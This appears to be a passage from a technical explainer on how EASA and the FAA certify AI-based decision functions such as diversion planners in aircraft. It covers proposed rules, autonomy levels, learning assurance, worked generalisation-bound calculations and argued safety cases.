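A developer may have proofs, simulations and a monitor for a decision function, but an aviation authority still has to accept them. As of early October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has binding rules specifically for AI in aircraft. EASA is drafting a general framework of objectives for developers to meet. The FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant and expects to write broader guidance from that experience. Both have concentrated on machine learning, so EASA's proposed rules do not yet cover planners that search in flight, although its definitions of AI appear to include them.

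### EASA's framework so far

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. No regulation imposes these objectives, but they already matter to developers because EASA can apply them to a particular aircraft through a certification review item. This is a document that settles how an applicant will deal with an issue the existing rules do not cover.

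Formal rules are being developed because of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in all industries. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act has limited direct application to civil aviation and relies on aviation law to incorporate its requirements. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divide that work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, changes to the rules for the aviation domains named in the Act, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes.

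EASA published the general framework on 10 November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. It covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in data without known answers. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA has left reinforcement learning and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI for later.

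AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation regulations. Until it appears, manufacturers can see what EASA wants from AI in general but not how the rules for approving an aircraft will change. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

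In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and systems that can work with no person present (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August. This draft is the most relevant EASA document for planners, but it is proposed guidance and would not be binding even in its final form.

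### How much the AI decides and how badly it can fail

EASA grades an AI-based system by how much it decides. EASA (2026) describes the levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The same diversion planner could belong to different levels depending on its use:

| Level | What the AI does | Example with the diversion planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts runway reports for storage |
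| 1 | Supports a person who decides | Recommends airport C and waits for the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Turns towards C unless the pilot overrides it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Flies to C with nobody on board able to take over |

NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2). At these levels, EASA does not accept a pilot's presence as sufficient evidence of safety. It wants the human role to be realistic in both normal and abnormal situations. The fortiss experiment supports this position, because most of the pilots who received only recommendations followed a poor one. A developer who relies on pilots to catch a planner's mistakes would need a similar trial that includes some deliberately poor advice.

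Acceptance also depends on how severe a failure would be. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes EASA as initially accepting machine learning only in applications where no learned component needs assurance level A or B, and only if the model was trained offline by supervised learning. If the safety assessment put a collision avoidance network at level B, EASA would not accept it, however good the evidence.

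Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, add that being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a learned component's level. An applicant who uses run-time assurance has a better argument for a lower level, because an independent monitor can stop many of the component's errors from affecting the flight. How far the monitor lowers the level would depend on the safety assessment and negotiation with EASA.

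The draft of Issue 03 may offer another way to lower the required assurance level. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes a proposed "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the required level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The idea suits emergency functions, which may save many aircraft for each one they endanger. But an applicant would need to count both the aircraft saved and those endangered, and the published totals for Auto GCAS include saves but omit failures and needless interventions.

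### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process in which engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts, up to the complete system. This does not work well for a neural network, because its weights are learned from data and engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, which it defines as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs it did not train on, and withstand small disturbances.

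The extra work forms a second V, so the whole process has the shape of a W. For a network that imitates a slower program, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs. They also define its operational design domain.
2. They collect examples, check them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
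3. They train several networks and use the validation set to choose one.
4. They measure the chosen network's performance on the test set.
5. Programmers turn the network into flight software under DO-178C, and engineers confirm that it still behaves like the network they trained.
6. The team tests the software within the aircraft's systems.

The operational design domain partly substitutes for traceability. Engineers cannot trace a given weight to a requirement, but they can determine whether a given input was within the conditions they prepared the network for. EASA requires developers to define this domain but does not explain in detail how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format and a set of procedures for defining it.

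Step 5 exists because models are usually trained on powerful computers with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft. The flight version may, for example, store each weight with fewer digits, which can change the scores slightly and reverse the order of two advisories. EASA asks applicants to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. They need to qualify the training tools only if they claim that the tools reliably produce a safe model. Otherwise they can test the resulting model instead of relying on the tools.

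### One objective, from requirement to evidence

Objective LM-04 in the concept paper is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how often the model will be wrong on inputs it has not seen. For example, if a network recommends a cruising altitude in place of a slower program that calculates the fuel burn at every available altitude, the bound limits how often the network will recommend the wrong altitude on such inputs.

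Flying at the recommended altitude must burn no more than 1 percent more fuel than flying at the best one in at least 98 percent of situations within the operational design domain. This developer can use the slower program as a test oracle because it computes the right answers. The team draws 50,000 situations at random, in the proportions it expects in service, and keeps them out of training. The network's recommendation exceeds this fuel limit in 600 of them, or 1.2 percent.

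The true failure rate could be higher than the rate in the sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl also use, the margin for n test situations at 99 percent confidence is

√(ln(100) / (2n))

For 50,000 situations the margin is 0.68 percentage points, so the team can claim a failure rate of no more than 1.88 percent, which meets the requirement. A formula that accounts for how rare the failures were would lower that limit to about 1.3 percent.

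The team then converts the network to run on the flight computer and repeats the test on the same situations. If the network now misses the target in 650 of them, the Hoeffding bound rises to 1.98 percent and the network still passes. With 700 misses, the bound would be 2.08 percent, and the team would have to justify the sharper formula, test more situations or improve the conversion.

A developer might hope to calculate a bound from the training data and the size of the network, without a separate test set. The simplest method of this kind counts how many different networks training could have produced, because with more candidates it is more likely that one fits the examples by luck. If the network has 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the margin becomes

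√((320,000 × ln(2) + ln(100)) / (2n))

With 50,000 training examples, the margin is 149 percentage points, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100 percent. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 1.1 billion examples. Researchers have better methods, but the calculation shows why an untouched test set is valuable.

The bound of 1.88 percent also does not show where the failures are. Suppose very cold air accounts for 1 percent of the test situations, or 500 of them, and the network gets all of them wrong. The other 100 failures are spread over everything else. The network still passes, but an airline that encounters very cold air on half its flights would get a poor recommendation about half the time. EASA's data objectives are meant to prevent this by requiring data that suits the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. An assessor should therefore ask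 for failure rates in separate parts of the domain as well as the average.

A 2 percent limit may be acceptable for altitude advice, because poor advice wastes fuel. It would not be acceptable for collision avoidance, where a developer would need stronger evidence, such as the German Aerospace Center's comparison of a network with every point in its table.

EASA also expects a model to be stable when its inputs change slightly. A developer cannot apply this to the model's choice, because a correct decision function has to switch somewhere. A better requirement would limit how much the outcome, such as flying time, can change at the switch. The two routes take almost the same time at the wind speed where the diversion planner should change from C to B. If the planner switched at the wrong wind speed, flying time would jump, and a stability test could detect that.

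### Where a hand-written planner belongs

EASA's definition of AI includes software that does not learn from examples, such as a planner written by programmers, which many people would call ordinary software. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's November 2025 slides for the agency, divides AI into machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter solve problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and they include "search and optimisation methods". The diversion planner fits this description because its planning model is a knowledge base and its search works out a route that nobody wrote down.

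The boundary with ordinary software is less clear than the list suggests. According to mefby, the draft of Issue 03 separates knowledge-based AI from traditional programs, in which people wrote every rule by hand and can trace each one. The planner partly fits both descriptions. A programmer wrote the rule that discards routes with too little fuel, and a tester can trace it to a requirement, but no line of code contains the decision to fly to C in this wind with this block closed. The planner therefore seems to belong with knowledge-based AI, whereas the hand-written rules of TCAS do not.

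Applied to the decision functions described so far, EASA's definitions give roughly this result:

| Decision function | EASA's category | Covered by NPA 2025-07 | What a developer can use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, as in TCAS | Ordinary software | Not applicable | DO-178C |
| Planner that searches in flight | Knowledge-based AI | No | DO-178C, plus project-specific agreement |
| ACAS X table | Unclear, because the optimisation ends before the flight | No | DO-178C and the existing ACAS X standards |
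| Network trained to copy a table | Supervised learning | Yes | Concept paper Issue 02, below levels A and B |
| Network trained by trial and error | Reinforcement learning | No | Nothing settled; draft Issue 03 is a guide |

For a hand-written planner, the standard in 2026 is still DO-178C, with DO-333 if the developer wants credit for proofs and DO-330 for tools such as a ground checker. None of these standards specifically addresses whether a plan is the best one or whether the planning model is accurate. If the authority wants evidence on either, it has to agree on the details with the applicant, through a certification review item in Europe or an issue paper in the United States.

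In its 2024 concept paper, EASA observed that some applicants were turning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards. These methods are well suited to proofs and plan checkers, yet the applicants who chose them have had to wait longer for guidance than developers of neural networks.

mefby describes the draft's approach to these systems as a sibling of learning assurance, with the knowledge base in place of the training data. Developers would have to show that the knowledge is correct, complete and representative. That would direct effort to the planning model, which plan checkers and certificates take as given. The developer would still need separate evidence that the search draws the right conclusions from the knowledge it has.

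Planning software used on the ground may be easier to approve. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. For example, an airline could use a complex planner to prepare diversion routes before departure and check every route with a simple, trusted program. If the airline also relied on each route being the fastest, the program would also need to check certificates showing this.

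### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started later and chose to learn from real applications before writing general rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI keeps AI within the existing safety process unless that process clearly falls short. The roadmap separates learned AI, which does not change after delivery, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in service, and the FAA intends to approve learned AI first. The roadmap also favours starting with functions whose failure would do little harm, and holds designers and developers accountable for what an AI system does.

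The test case was a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, so it is similar to the networks that compress the ACAS Xu tables. The pilot always decides, and the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process to the FAA, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

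Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from this that developers can certify new machine learning algorithms under existing processes. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins. Their claim goes slightly further than the facts they give, because an approved issue paper settles how the applicant will show compliance but does not authorise the finished equipment. This issue paper also concerns one small advisory function, which replaced an existing algorithm that the developers could compare it with. A developer of a diversion planner would find it harder to produce the right answers for comparison.

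Europe has fewer examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 does not name an approved function. Regulators have accepted automated decisions with more at stake, including those made by the ACAS Xa tables and Garmin's Autoland. Both systems predate EASA's first guidance on machine learning, issued in December 2021, so they do not show that developers can meet the newer objectives.

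In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and demonstrate on the finished model:

- precision, or how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- the level of statistical confidence in its output
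- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs

The altitude network's test gives figures for some of these. Its measured error is 1.2 percent, and the team has 99 percent confidence that the true error is below 1.88 percent. EASA would ask for similar numbers under LM-04, so a developer who applies to both authorities could reuse much of the evidence. But EASA also wants assurance about how the developer gathered the data and trained the model, while the FAA puts more weight on measurements of the trained model.

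This difference has affected a standard intended for both. A joint group from EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies behind many aviation standards, is writing ED-324/ARP6983, which covers the development of machine learning. The standard uses a W-shaped process like EASA's and leaves DO-178C in place for the software that runs the finished model. The group limited the first edition to frozen models from supervised learning, at levels C and D only, because it could not agree on guidance for A and B. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the group was aiming to complete that edition by mid-2026.

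EASA worried that the standard might come too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objected more fundamentally that the draft emphasised the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. This objection has merit, because a team can follow every step and still train a network that turns the aircraft into an intruder's path, as the ACAS Xu prototypes did in Bak and Tran's analysis. But measurements cannot entirely replace the process. A failure rate of 1.2 percent means little if some of the test situations were also in the training set, and an assessor can discover that only from records of how the team handled its data.

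### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The Overarching Properties offer a way to seek approval without following a prescribed list of development activities. The applicant instead argues that the system has three properties:

- intent: the behaviour the developers wrote down is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people actually want
- correctness: the system does what the developers wrote down, under foreseeable operating conditions
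- innocuity: any part of the system that the written behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect

Because the properties are stated without reference to code, data or training, they apply equally to search programs and neural networks. For the diversion planner, intent is probably the hardest to establish. A planner can meet the requirement "Return the fastest route that obeys the rules" and still send every aircraft to Hanover after Hamburg closes. Testing against the requirement cannot reveal this problem, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as pilots, past diversions and simulated emergencies.

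Most of the mathematical evidence supports correctness. Evidence of correctness would include a proof that best-first search finds the fastest route, a certificate with each answer and tests on the flight computer. It would also have to cover "foreseeable operating conditions", which include wind data that is an hour old. The applicant would have to show how much wind error the planner can tolerate before the aircraft runs out of fuel.

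Innocuity covers parts of the system that are not needed to meet the requirements. Suppose the planner contains a setting, left over from development, that makes it return the first complete route it finds. The applicant would have to remove it or show that nothing in flight can switch it on. Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because engineers cannot identify which weights are unnecessary. The applicant would probably have to argue about the network's behaviour instead, for example by showing that a monitor rejects any input outside the operational design domain.

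A 2026 research report for the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues applies the approach to machine learning, using an AI system that helps line up an aircraft with a runway. They build the case from arguments with explicit premises and use safety assessments at several levels to look for failures peculiar to machine learning. An invented argument for the diversion planner illustrates the idea:

- Premise: the plan checker rejects every leg that crosses a closed block.
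- Premise: the aircraft flies only plans that the checker has accepted.
- Premise: the checker's list of closures stays accurate until the aircraft lands.
- Conclusion: the aircraft never flies a planned route through closed airspace.

A proof could support the statement about the checker, and tests of the aircraft's systems could support the statement about which plans the aircraft flies. The premise about closures is the weak one, because a block may close ten minutes after the planner returns its route. Stating that premise explicitly helps the assessor see what to ask about, and the developer might respond by rerunning the checker whenever a closure is reported.

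### Prescribed objectives or an argued case

The best reason to prefer prescribed objectives is that they make approval predictable. A manufacturer can estimate the cost of meeting DO-178C before it starts, and two assessors who review the same evidence have a reasonable chance of agreeing. The FAA and EASA both accept the standard, so a manufacturer can use the same work for both. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that without similar agreement on machine learning, duplicated work would probably make the technology too expensive for anyone to use. They have a commercial interest, but the concern is realistic, especially for a small supplier.

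An argued case also depends heavily on its reviewers. An argument that looks rigorous can still contain an error, as the published derivation for the verified optimisation solver apparently did. If every applicant submits a different style of argument, the authority will need assessors with enough time and mathematical knowledge to find such errors. With a fixed list, assessors can at least check that the applicant has covered every known item.

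However, a developer can meet an objective without learning anything about safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve full structural coverage of a neural network. The assessor can then mark the objective as met while knowing almost nothing about the network's decisions. An applicant required to explain why that coverage supported a claim of safety could not do so. For new techniques, the benefit of requiring such an explanation probably outweighs the loss of predictability, because the objectives in DO-178C reflect experience with software whose behaviour is determined by its branches.

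Some engineers think the technique used to implement a function should not matter. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who describes how Collins approached the FAA, says "we verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whatever the implementation. That is a sensible goal, but the implementation determines what evidence about behaviour is available. A few tests and an analysis of the code may be enough for a smooth control law, while a planner may need a certificate with every answer.

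For planners, the choice between the two approaches is mostly theoretical for now, because neither authority has a finished list of objectives for search. The first applicants will have to make their own case for whatever DO-178C does not cover, such as the quality of the plans and the accuracy of the planning model. Another speaker in the Autonomy Global article says the FAA wants industry to help teach it in this way. Later developers may have to meet objectives based on those early arguments, including any mistakes the assessors missed.
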